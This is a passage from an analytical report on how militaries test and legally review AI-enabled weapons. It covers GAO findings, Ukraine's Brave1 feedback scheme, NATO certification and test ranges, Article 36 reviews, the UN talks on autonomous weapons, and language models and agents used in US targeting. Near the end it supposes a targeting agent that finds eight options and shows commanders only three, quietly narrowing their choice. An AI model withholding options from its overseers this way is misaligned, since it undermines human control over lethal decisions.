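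*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a law article, argues that the people who grant and use waivers need judgement to decide which safeguards a project can do without, and that the department is losing the experienced acquisition staff who could exercise it. The article treats the gap between the power to waive safeguards and the capacity to oversee procurement as a risk to the integrity of the process.

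### Testing in short cycles

GAO's report of December 2025 offers a way to reconcile much of this. The auditors compared the department's test policies with practices they had found at leading companies. They also visited three military test organisations and read documents from eight weapons programmes. They looked for four practices:

- Testers help to plan the programme from the beginning.
- Tests happen repeatedly as the design improves, and combine developmental with operational testing.
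- Testers can use the developers' digital twin, a computer model of the product.
- Users give feedback throughout.

The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most of the department's weapons spending, largely omitted them. A fast-track programme could therefore skip traditional steps without adopting the testing that makes fast development safer.

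GAO made 13 recommendations, mainly that the department and the armed services write the four practices into their policies. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In her August 2026 letter, Warren wrote that the department had not yet addressed any of them. In November 2025, Hegseth had ordered a wider overhaul of acquisition, which includes modernising test infrastructure but also reducing test oversight. GAO had already finished its draft and did not assess the overhaul.

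Thirty days can be enough for a serious test if the preparation is complete. A computer can run a new detector on thousands of stored pictures in hours, but trials with people take longer. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and 15 operators who each judged ten staged cases a day would need 20 working days. In practice they would need more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. A month is too short to film a new region in different weather, label the pictures, recruit operators and set up an independent test team, so all of that has to be done before the new model arrives.

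Testing more often doesn't reduce the evidence each version needs, either. A team that replaced its model every month and wanted to rule out the same failure rate each time would need almost 36,000 trials a year. It could reuse older results only if it could argue that the new version behaved like the old one, which is difficult with a retrained model. Short cycles therefore require permanent test staff, and more of them at the start of a programme. The department has adopted the faster schedule while cutting the office that would oversee many of the tests.

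### Waivers and advisory methods

GAO left guidance out of its assessment of the department's test policies because guidance is "generally not binding and therefore optional to follow". Most of the AI-specific methods that American officials have taken from research are in such guidance, so a programme office can already ignore them without a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board.

| Where the method appears | Can the board waive it? | Effect on the imaginary drone |
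|---|---|---|
| Statute | No | The test goes ahead unless the law itself allows an exception |
| Department directive, instruction or manual | Yes, unless a statute also requires it | The test can lapse, but only after someone decides to drop it |
| Signed contract | Not by waiving a department rule alone | The supplier still owes the evidence unless the parties change the contract |
| Advisory guidance | There is nothing to waive | The programme office can skip the method and leave no record |

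A waiver can still make an advisory method irrelevant. The binding instruction requires a test plan, and the guidance helps a team choose suitable AI measures for that plan. If the board waived the plan, the drone team would have little reason to consult the guidance. Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his memo, so officials could rewrite or withdraw a method without involving the board.

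Congress could protect a method by putting it into law, but statutes are poorly suited to technical details that researchers may revise the next year. Section 1533 is a compromise. It requires the department to produce a framework for assessing models but lets the department write much of it. The board cannot waive the duty to have a framework, but it may be able to waive particular tests within it unless Congress has required those too.

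## What have other ministries and alliances adopted?

Ukraine already buys weapons at the speed Hegseth wants, and much of its evidence about them comes from the front rather than from test ranges. NATO and the European Defence Agency have done more to describe assurance in advance, but most of what they have published is voluntary for members.

### Buying weapons through Brave1

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation set up Brave1 in early 2023 to connect arms start-ups, investors and military units. Brave1 gives grants, arranges tests and runs an online market with about 800 manufacturers and more than 3,000 products. Columbia SIPA's *Speed & Scale* (2026) describes Brave1 in detail. Graduate students did the research for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, largely through interviews. They report that more than 1,500 units can order directly from manufacturers, and that orders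 take seven days or less on average to reach the front.

Products still go through some assurance before a unit receives them. A panel of experts rates each grant application for novelty, complexity, maturity and potential to scale. Brave1 then tests funded products in rear areas and assigns the promising ones to a unit with suitable needs and experience. As few as a quarter of the funded projects get that far. Safety is not one of the panel's criteria, though a product that endangered its own crew would presumably do badly in the tests.

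Products reportedly also have to pass a legal and ethical review before Brave1 funds or lists them. Goussac and Boulanin say the review covers Ukrainian law, international humanitarian law and NATO-compatible standards, but that few details of how it works are available. The Ministry of Digital Transformation has said it does not plan to propose regulating AI in defence, because it wants innovation to stay fast.

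In March 2026, the Ministry of Defence also simplified codification, the registration that prepares a product for official procurement. Manufacturers no longer need confirmation that the armed forces urgently need the product, but that confirmation was never evidence of quality. The ministry also streamlined its ammunition tests, which could remove real evidence of quality, depending on which tests it dropped.

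### How feedback from units works as evidence

Soldiers who buy through the Brave1 market can post public reviews, which manufacturers and later buyers read. Brave1 also sends specialists to the front to ask how equipment performs. But most of the data comes from a reward scheme called ePoints. A unit submits video of a successful drone strike, Brave1 verifies it, and the unit receives points to spend on the market. The number of points depends on the target, and the General Staff and Brave1's leaders meet weekly to adjust the values. Ukraine counted nearly 820,000 targets hit in 2025.

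Since March 2026, according to Columbia SIPA, the ministry has used these battlefield data to generate its drone procurement requests automatically. This is close to the fourth degree of uptake, because a product's record affects a decision that could go against it. However, this check happens only after the product's first use, before the next order.

Feedback from the front works well when a failure is obvious to the user. At Pokrovsk, an elite Russian drone unit noticed that most Ukrainian jammers covered frequencies around 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz, and switched its drones to around 3 gigahertz. Ukrainian troops saw at once that their jammers had stopped working. One unit asked for help through Brave1, and new broadband jammers reached the front within a month. The old jammers would probably have passed a range test planned six months earlier, because it would have used the old frequencies.

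The front in Ukraine also supplies realistic test data. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a set of proposed rules for testing military AI, calls for data from conditions as close as possible to deployment and allows synthetic data where real data are scarce. In Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom, developers can train and test models on visual and thermal images from the battlefield. The maker of the imaginary drone's detector could find images there of real armour under nets. Brave1 would need to withhold some of these images from developers for verification.

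### What the front cannot show

A record of successful strikes leaves out the flights that failed. Suppose units make 300 successful strikes in 1,000 flights with one model of drone, and 200 in 400 flights with another. The second model has the higher success rate, 50 per cent against 30, but a count of strikes would rank the first higher. To compare products fairly, the ministry needs to know how often crews launched each one, but crews have little reason to send in video of a miss.

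The record also over-represents the best crews. About 400 units take part in ePoints, and the top 50 account for around 70 per cent of recorded strikes. On average, a unit in the top 50 records about 16 times as many strikes as a unit outside it. A drone that does well with the best crews may do much worse with an average one.

Buyers also can't always tell which version of a product the evidence describes. Units often modify drones in their own workshops to meet an immediate need. If a unit replaces the radio and then posts a good review, the next buyer may receive a drone with the original radio. Evidence also goes out of date quickly, because the enemy can adopt a new technology within three months of its first use.

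Rare errors that nobody notices are the hardest to find. Suppose the army removed the operator from the imaginary drone, which then wrongly struck a civilian vehicle on one flight in 1,000. Suppose also that someone recognised only one in 20 of those strikes as a mistake. The chance that a flight led to a reported mistake would be 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, and the chance of no reports in 10,000 flights would be

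(1 − 0.00005)^10,000 ≈ 0.61

The army would therefore probably have recorded no failures, despite about ten wrong strikes. An analyst who treated this as 10,000 trials without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.03 per cent, when the true rate was 0.1 per cent.

The reward scheme could make such errors harder to find because it gives crews a reason to describe a doubtful vehicle as military. Brave1 checks the video, which offers some protection, but footage from the attacking drone usually ends at impact and may not show who was inside. Brave1 could reduce both problems by awarding points for footage of failures and having independent analysts investigate a random sample of confirmed strikes.

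Brave1 also covers only part of Ukrainian procurement. Columbia SIPA is enthusiastic about the programme but acknowledges that units at corps level and below still obtain the vast majority of their systems independently. Those purchases may produce good evidence too, but much of it probably stays within the unit.

### NATO's unfinished certification standard

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence. The reliability principle commits them to testing and assurance throughout an application's life cycle, including through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". NATO then created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice, with a certification standard as one of its main products.

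NATO describes this as a process standard in the board's founding text. Such a standard would normally cover how a team develops and manages a system, without setting a maximum error rate. NATO's own bodies will have to comply once the board issues it, and the leaders of their AI projects must periodically assess themselves against the six principles. Member states can choose whether to use the board's tools. Each member nominates one person to the board, and that person may come from a university, so researchers have a direct route into its work. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption.

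Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of 2023 as the deadline for the standard. In its revised AI strategy of 2024, NATO still listed recommendations on testing and certification among the things it needed to develop. Tessa McDermid's 2026 commentary *Encoded Bias* describes the certification framework as still in development. Self-assessment is a weak substitute for certification if the team already assumes its system is safe, as happened with the Nimrod.

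McDermid also mentions a 2026 paper from NATO's research organisation that proposes a way to assess AI systems against the six principles. The method builds on an existing model for evaluating how automated systems handle uncertain information. She says gaps in measurement remain, including a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping a model accurate. The paper shows that NATO's researchers are working on the problem, but not that officials have adopted the method.

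NATO's later policy puts more emphasis on speed. In the Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026, NATO (2026) orders its digital services to promote and accelerate AI "with consideration for" the principles, a looser phrase than its 2021 promise of testing. The strategy is advisory for member states but becomes mandatory when they join shared networks for NATO consultations or operations. That rule is mainly meant to make national systems work together, so it would do little to show that the imaginary drone's detector was reliable.

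### NATO's badge for tested products

NATO has made more progress with testing particular products. In the *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), NATO leaders agreed that members should generally be able to acquire new technology within 24 months, and finish testing and integration within 12 months of identifying a possible solution. To help them, NATO is setting up "innovation ranges", which are permanent sites for testing in realistic conditions, and an "innovation badge" for products that have been through tests.

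The *UK Defence Journal* lists six ranges, in Latvia, Estonia, Finland, Sweden, Italy and the Netherlands. The busiest is at Sēlija in Latvia, which specialises in drones and defences against them. Seventeen companies, four of them Ukrainian, took part in its first campaign of 2026, according to another *UK Defence Journal* report. In July 2026, NATO (2026) still described the ranges as a pilot.

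A badge scores a system from one to ten in each of several scenarios, such as protecting a convoy or a border. Observers from the other ranges attend each test to make sure everyone uses the same method. NATO officials compare the scheme to the Common Criteria, a framework for evaluating the security of computer products, and stress that the badge offers a level of assurance, not a formal certificate. They expected a first pilot in September 2026.

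Separate scores for each scenario are a real improvement on a single pass mark, but a buyer also needs to know how many trials each score represents. Suppose a system faces 20 target drones on a range and stops them all. With 95 per cent confidence, this rules out only a failure rate above about 14 per cent. At that rate, and if failures were independent, the chance that at least one of ten attacking drones would get through is

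1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 0.78

A system could therefore get a perfect result in a small trial and still usually fail against a group of ten. The badge also concerns the performance of the whole system, and would give little information about how a supplier trained a learned component or how that component behaves in conditions the range did not reproduce.

On 5 November 2026, NATO (2026) launched a marketplace for counter-drone equipment. At launch it offered 16 systems from five companies, all already deployed in allied countries and Ukraine. Cazalet (2026), in *Procurement in one day*, explains that buyers choose from products tested and verified for four reference scenarios:

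- Point protection covers a small site, such as a command post.
- Area protection covers a site up to 3 kilometres across, such as an airbase.
- Border protection covers a 20-kilometre stretch.
- Convoy protection covers up to 300 metres of vehicles moving at up to 50 kilometres an hour.

These descriptions are a useful start to an operational design domain, but they specify the size of the task better than its difficulty. For example, a 20-kilometre border is easier to watch in flat farmland than in wooded hills. NATO's launch announcements did not identify the individual products either, so outsiders could not match a product to its test results.

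### The European Defence Agency's white paper

The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation among EU members, published the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in 2025. A dedicated working group wrote it, with annexes on risk analysis, standards, use cases and existing toolkits. According to a research record at Delft University of Technology, EU defence ministries approved the paper on 9 December 2024. The record also describes an academic's contributions to the chapters on the definition of AI and on law, so researchers helped to write the text as well as supplying some of its references.

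One annex divides trustworthiness into a numbered list of properties, with definitions, references and metrics. For one property, the European Defence Agency tells testers to measure delays, errors and deviations, introduce errors deliberately and simulate attacks. Testers of the imaginary drone could feed its detector corrupted frames and pictures of painted vehicles, then record how its mistakes change. These tests are sensible, but the entry includes no pass mark, so a programme office would have to decide how many mistakes to accept.

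The same annex cites academic work on reproducibility in AI, including a paper about measuring the consistency of a clinical decision tool. Borrowing from medicine is reasonable because doctors and military analysts both need to know whether a system would give the same answer if they repeated a measurement. The use cases refer to numbered requirements. In one of them, the European Defence Agency calls for operators to have a clear view of the system's status, so that they understand the decisions and their consequences. A team could use these links to trace a requirement to the situation that justifies it, but would still have to design a trial to test whether operators understand.

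Ministries approved the white paper, so it counts as more than a mention, and "recommended" is probably the right level of adoption. A white paper does not oblige a programme office to use its metrics, and ministry approval is not evidence that any programme has used them.

### National principles and China

France and Japan have also adopted principles for military AI, and Canada committed in 2024 to developing some, according to SIPRI. Principles like these usually call for reliability without explaining how a supplier should demonstrate it. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states apply such commitments when they speed up procurement.

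In 2017, Xi Jinping called for faster "military intelligentisation", which means integrating AI and other new technologies into the joint force. Goussac and Boulanin connect this to a strategy of "multidomain precision warfare", in which Chinese forces would attack weak points in American systems, such as satellite links and supply chains. They base their account of that strategy partly on an American analyst's testimony to a US commission. China also has a policy of military–civil fusion, under which it tries to bring civilian technology into military use and experiments with new AI.

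None of this shows how the Chinese military decides that a learned component is good enough, including who tests a system, how much evidence they need and whether anyone can refuse to accept it. Published research on assurance would help show what Chinese engineers know, but a paper on verifying neural networks could come from a laboratory whose work the military never uses. The lack of public information about tests is not good evidence that China skips them, since any military has reasons to keep its acceptance criteria secret.

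### The approaches compared

| Approach | What officials ask for | Source of the method | Degree of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's Brave1 | Tests in rear areas and trials with units, then reviews and video of strikes | Wartime practice and Brave1's own analysts | Checked before further orders, but much of the evidence arrives only after first use |
| NATO's review board | Self-assessment, and later a certification standard | A board that can include academics | Self-assessment required of NATO's own projects; tools voluntary for members |
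| NATO's badge | Tests by common procedures in set scenarios | Similar to the Common Criteria for computer security | Meant for officials to check before purchase, but voluntary |
| European Defence Agency's white paper | Numbered properties with metrics, and risk analysis | Standards, academic papers and academic contributors | Recommended |
| China's public policy | Integration of AI into the joint force | Not established | Not established |

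### Do allies accept each other's evidence?

Allies have begun to accept each other's evidence, mainly for counter-drone equipment, but they have no general duty to do so. In the *Rapid Adoption Action Plan*, NATO asks members to voluntarily speed up "cross-recognition of certification standards". Even if members fully recognised a standard, a ministry could accept the test method and still suspect that a foreign laboratory had applied it badly. The use of visiting observers at NATO's ranges is a good way to address that suspicion.

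The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026) reports that members can buy from the new marketplace without another tender. This settles the competition between suppliers, but the buyer may still need evidence about its own terrain, operators and enemies. NATO hopes that the badge will also save members from conducting a national evaluation from scratch.

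Whether that is wise depends on how much detail accompanies the score. If one ally tested the imaginary drone's detector mostly over desert, a second ally expecting to fight in forest would badly underestimate the miss rate if it had only the overall figure. With separate miss rates for desert and forest, the second ally could reweight them for its own terrain without repeating the test.

Allies therefore need to exchange detailed results as well as badges, and even NATO's researchers find this difficult. According to a NATO research report quoted by the NATO Association of Canada, there is "no standardized mechanism" for sharing data across NATO's research groups or nations. One of these groups is developing a repeatable way to assess language models that would apply across NATO countries, according to NATO STO, the alliance's research organisation. A common method would make results easier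 to compare, but members would still have to agree to release them.

Evidence from Ukraine often reaches allies through manufacturers. Under the Test in Ukraine scheme, foreign companies can run trials with frontline troops themselves or have Brave1 coordinate them. If Brave1 coordinates the trials, the company receives a structured report with performance data and user comments, according to Digital State, a Ukrainian government site. About 45 foreign companies applied soon after the launch, according to DefenseMirror's *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine*. A ministry that sees "tested in Ukraine" in a brochure should ask for the whole report, including the number of failed missions, because the company has an incentive to quote only the best results.

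Updates also complicate shared evidence. NATO's badge covers the configuration that the range tested, and significant changes reduce its validity. Officials told the *UK Defence Journal* that minor updates may fall within the existing assurance, but that members were still negotiating which updates would qualify. The size of an update to a learned component is a poor guide to its effects. The ranges could instead keep a set of test data that suppliers never see, retest the system on it after each retraining, and withdraw the badge if performance fell in any scenario.

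## Can assurance evidence show that a weapon can be used lawfully?

A ministry that accepts an ally's test results for a drone must still find out whether it can use the drone lawfully. The two countries may have joined different treaties, and the ministry may expect to use the drone in a city when the ally tested it over farmland. Lawyers can use much of the evidence in a safety case, but they have to draw different conclusions from it.

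### What a weapon review decides

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewer checks whether a treaty bans this type of weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

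A review concerns the weapon's normal, expected use. A soldier can murder a prisoner with any rifle, but that doesn't make rifles unlawful.

Article 36 binds only the parties to the protocol, which include Britain and Ukraine but not Turkey or the United States. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined the protocol. But in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey declined to acknowledge that a draft UN text on autonomous weapons, including a paragraph on legal reviews, reflected settled customary law. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in private, and no international body checks the result.

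With a rifle, the lawyer reviews the weapon and the soldier decides whom to shoot. When software identifies targets, it takes over part of the soldier's task, so the reviewer also has to consider the rules for individual attacks:

- **Distinction:** Attackers may target only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.
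- **Proportionality:** They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

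### Why a safety case does not settle the matter

A howitzer whose shells never explode in the barrel and always land within a few metres of the aim point could have an excellent safety case, but its crew could still shell a hospital with it. The rules that protect civilians wouldn't forbid the use of a rocket launcher that sometimes burns its own crew, even though its safety case would be poor.

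Safety engineers mostly try to prevent harm to anyone. An army buys a weapon to harm some people and not others, so a legal reviewer needs to know who is likely to get hurt. A safety case can cover part of this. For example, the imaginary drone's safety requirement limits how often the detector wrongly proposes a civilian vehicle as a target, which is close to a requirement about distinction.

However, the legal categories don't always match what a camera shows. Under the protocol, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, so a detector can be trained to recognise one. A civilian lorry full of ammunition is military because of its use, but it may look just like one carrying food. A tank's crew may also have surrendered, in which case the law protects them even though the tank looks the same.

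The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature and to prohibit systems that target people directly. These limits would bring the legal category of permitted targets closer to one that engineers can test. A detector would still have to account for surrender and for captured or abandoned vehicles.

Proportionality is further from anything a detector measures. Suppose the drone correctly finds a tank beside a farmhouse with a family inside. Destroying the tank would bring a large military advantage if it was about to fire on a column of troops, but very little if it had broken down and been abandoned. The detector's output would be the same in both cases. Engineers can estimate how likely a strike is to damage the house, but a commander has to judge the value of destroying the tank at that moment.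 Wood and colleagues similarly argue that a military AI system on its own rarely shows whether its use is permissible, and that the context and limits of use usually matter far more.

### Two detectors with the same accuracy

Suppose an army tests two detectors on the same 10,000 vehicles. Each makes 100 mistakes, so both are 99 per cent accurate.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles missed, out of 1,000 | 95 | 5 |
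| Ordinary civilian vehicles wrongly proposed, out of 8,900 | 5 | 60 |
| Ambulances wrongly proposed, out of 100 | 0 | 35 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 100 |

Failing to recognize a tank is a military problem, but it does not violate the rule of distinction. Almost all of A's mistakes are of this kind. B proposes attacks on 95 civilian vehicles, including more than a third of the ambulances, which the law specially protects.

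A mistaken attack may be lawful if the attacker took all feasible precautions and reasonably believed that the vehicle was military. But an army that had seen B's results would know about the ambulances. It would struggle to argue that it had taken all feasible precautions if it sent B's proposals to hurried operators without a further check.

Even separate error rates for civilian and military vehicles can hide a legal problem. Suppose A's five wrong proposals had all been ambulances. Its accuracy would be the same, and it would still meet the drone's limit of one wrong proposal per 1,000 civilian vehicles, but it would have proposed one in 20 ambulances. The reviewer therefore needs an error rate for each legally important group, and enough examples to estimate each one. A actually made no mistakes on 100 ambulances, but that rules out only an error rate above about 3 per cent.

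The share of military vehicles in an area matters too. In the test, one vehicle in ten was armoured, and about 9 per cent of B's proposals were civilian vehicles. Now suppose only one in 100 is armoured, and the error rates stay the same. Among 10,000 vehicles, B would propose:

- 100 × 0.995 ≈ 100 armoured vehicles
- 9,900 × 95/9,000 ≈ 105 civilian vehicles

More than half of B's proposals would now be wrong, although the detector hasn't changed. For A, the share of wrong proposals would rise from about 0.5 to 6 per cent. A reviewer could reasonably approve a detector for use on a front line full of tanks but prohibit it on a road far behind the front.

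### Evidence about limits and control

During the UN talks in September 2026, Mexico argued that legal reviews are needed to identify in advance the conditions that make the use of an autonomous weapon lawful, according to another United Nations transcript. The operational design domain can help a reviewer write such conditions. If the drone's engineers tested it only over farmland in daylight, the reviewer has evidence for a condition that limits it to farmland in daylight. Troops also have to be able to follow the condition, so a map and a time limit are more useful than "Use only where civilians are unlikely."

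The experts' group that conducts these talks, the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems), included similar limits in an earlier draft. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), it suggested that states restrict the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. Suppose the army removed the drone's operator and used detector A in the region with little armour. If its errors were independent, the chance that at least one of ten strikes would hit a civilian vehicle would be

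1 − 0.943^10 ≈ 0.44

With a limit of two strikes, it would be 0.11. The limit gives people a chance to find a fault before the drone repeats it many times, though it doesn't make any single strike more accurate.

Predictability has a more direct legal role, because the draft would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. A low average error rate is not enough to show that they can. If a detector makes all its mistakes on vehicles with roof racks, a commander can plan around them, but if the mistakes have no known pattern, the commander can only accept or refuse the average risk. The draft also calls on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use. A detector that kept learning would soon differ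 from the version the lawyers had reviewed.

Evidence about operators bears on the duty to take precautions. Suppose trials show that operators can take 15 seconds to notice a civilian car pulling up beside a target and order the munition to abort. The munition then needs 10 seconds to divert somewhere harmless, so an abort is reliable only if the car arrives at least 25 seconds before impact. If the whole flight lasts 20 seconds, operators can't rely on the abort button to protect anyone who arrives after launch. The reviewer could require the army to watch the area for longer before launch or to use the munition only where traffic is unlikely.

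### Joining the review to testing

If the lawyers first see the drone at acceptance, they may find that nobody counted its errors on ambulances, and the contract may not require the supplier to count them. The wording of Article 36 supports starting legal review earlier because it covers study and development as well as acquisition. Goussac and Boulanin find that legal obligations and policy commitments together support rigorous testing throughout a system's life.

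The legal scholar Damian Copeland has proposed a "functional" review for autonomous weapons. The reviewer identifies which of the system's functions the law governs, such as recognising a military vehicle, and asks whether the system can perform them lawfully. This approach suits learned components well because engineers can design a test for each function. It suits proportionality judgements less well, unless commanders make them before launch and the weapon only has to stay within the limits they set.

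Realistic scenarios can help lawyers and testers work on the same problem. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes a collection of scenarios from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, about possible uses of autonomous weapons and the difficulties of complying with the law. Testers could stage a scenario, for example by parking an ambulance next to a tank, and lawyers could decide beforehand which outcomes would rule out approval.

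Few states publish their review procedures. Britain published an outline of its procedure in 2016, and Australia described its own to the UN talks in 2018. Australia followed this in 2019 with a paper that links legal review to the rest of its "system of control" for weapons, which covers design, testing, training and use. Outlines like these don't show how the lawyers judged a particular detector.

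Updates are the hardest part of any joint procedure. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS called for a fresh review of changes that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to delete "significant" because the word could make the rule too permissive. The concern is reasonable, because nobody knows whether retraining has had a significant impact until someone tests the new version. But a team that retrains its detector every few weeks can't hold a full legal review each time. The lawyers could instead approve a fixed set of tests and limits for each group of vehicles. Engineers would run the tests after every update and send the detector back to the lawyers if any result fell outside the limits.

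Networks of sensors and weapons make it harder to say what lawyers should review. In its September 2026 report, the UN group characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components, "operating together", that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. An earlier draft had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The group's chair said the new phrase had the same meaning. Aurel Sari disagrees in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A network might use different sensors to find a target on different days, so it may not be possible to determine in advance which components will operate together. Read literally, the characterisation could make sensors and analysis software subject to Article 36 because they might contribute to an autonomous attack. Sari thinks it is unclear whether the group intended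 this.

The literal reading would cover some decision-support software that currently isn't reviewed, but it could also give lawyers an enormous number of combinations to consider. At a minimum, a review of the imaginary drone using its own camera shouldn't count as a review of the same drone receiving targets from another aircraft's radar.

### Can a number stand in for legal judgement?

Many lawyers object to using an error rate as the test of lawfulness. Humanitarian law sets no permitted percentage of mistaken attacks. The rule about doubt applies to each person or object individually, so a low average error rate doesn't remove doubt about a particular target. A threshold might also encourage commanders to treat a certain number of civilian deaths as already approved.

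Engineers can reply that refusing to set an error limit doesn't remove the errors. Someone still decides that a detector is good enough, and without a stated limit, nobody can check that decision or write it into a contract. Goussac and Boulanin similarly want states to publish expectations in procurement that give suppliers concrete specifications, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols.

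The two positions are compatible if the acceptable error rate is used only to reject weapons. A detector that proposes a third of all ambulances as targets should fail before anyone considers a particular attack. If a detector passes, it still needs a legal review, and a commander still has to judge each attack, or at least set the limits within which the weapon operates. The acceptable error rate may also have to change over time. If a second photograph from another angle would be easy to take and would halve the wrong proposals, taking it may become a feasible precaution, and the earlier rate would no longer be a good guide.

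Engineers have to check a detector's confidence scores against real results, because a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that nine out of ten vehicles with that score are armoured. They have to repeat the check where armoured vehicles are rarer. Even then, they can't tell from the scores how much doubt the law allows when they set a confidence threshold.

### The UN talks after November 2026

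States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. In September, the group holding these discussions reported an agreed set of elements for a possible instrument. On 21 November, the parties failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The parties instead gave the group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

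Under the December 2025 draft, states "should" hold legal reviews and ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, partly through testing and evaluation that includes realistic simulations. They "should" also reduce automation bias and bias in data. The draft did not specify how much evidence was needed or require independent testers.

The wording of the duty to conduct legal reviews appears to have become stronger by September. Turkey's representative listed several paragraphs that used "must", including the one on legal reviews, but said that each applied only to the extent of a state's existing obligations. The representative did not describe any of them as being about testing, although the list was not meant to be complete.

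The wording on understanding may have become weaker. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September the chair said he had changed one paragraph to call for ensuring that something "can be understood", because understanding is difficult to ensure. He was probably referring to the provision that had included testing. A supplier could meet the weaker wording with a clear manual, while the stronger wording would require evidence that operators had understood it.

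The talks have not yet created a binding duty to test. Turkey said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Under that condition, states could still be required to test their own weapons, but other states would have little way to check whether they had done so.

The chair also removed a paragraph on acquiring weapons. In the December draft, it said that states "shall refrain" from acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Parties to Additional Protocol I lose little from the deletion because they must still review a weapon when they acquire it. For states outside the protocol, the paragraph could have been a first step towards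 an international rule against buying such weapons.

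## Do the methods hold for language models and AI agents?

Existing assurance methods partly carry over to language models and AI agents, but they can support only narrow claims about these systems. A drone's detector has one task, so engineers and lawyers can at least agree on which mistakes to count. The possible mistakes of a language model are much harder to list, because it learns from huge amounts of text and will produce an answer to almost any question. The US armed forces used language models in targeting support during the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and are now building AI agents on top of such models.

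### Language models in the Iran campaign

Palantir's Maven Smart System puts intelligence from many sources on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets, and users can review them, compare the available weapons and order a strike in the same software. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets".

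These figures cover the whole targeting system, of which the language model, Anthropic's Claude, was only one part. According to CSIS, language models appear to add two things: analysts can ask questions in ordinary language, and the model can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. An unnamed official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

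Accounts of Claude's exact role differ. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, but "the system" could mean Maven as a whole. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as more like a sophisticated interface that links Maven's other modules and does not recommend targets directly. Testers would need to know which account is right. They would mainly count wrong or incomplete summaries if Claude is an interface, but would also have to compare its rankings with those of experts if it ranks targets.

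The war's best-known targeting error, a Tomahawk strike that killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, seems to have started with old data. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016, a change that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed. Defense One concludes that Maven let the process move faster than people could check it. That is plausible, but a slower process could also have missed the outdated record. A language model could summarise such a record perfectly and still contribute to a disaster, so testing the model alone would not reveal the danger.

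### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026, the US Department of Defense launched Agent Network, one of Hegseth's seven pace-setting projects. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply the underlying technology. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

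However, commanders can only choose among the options they see. If an agent finds eight possible responses and presents three, it has made part of the decision. Testing therefore has to cover what the agent leaves out as well as what it recommends.

The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but its announcement names no test method, pass mark or independent tester. The announcement therefore does not yet count as even a mention of a research method on the scale of uptake.

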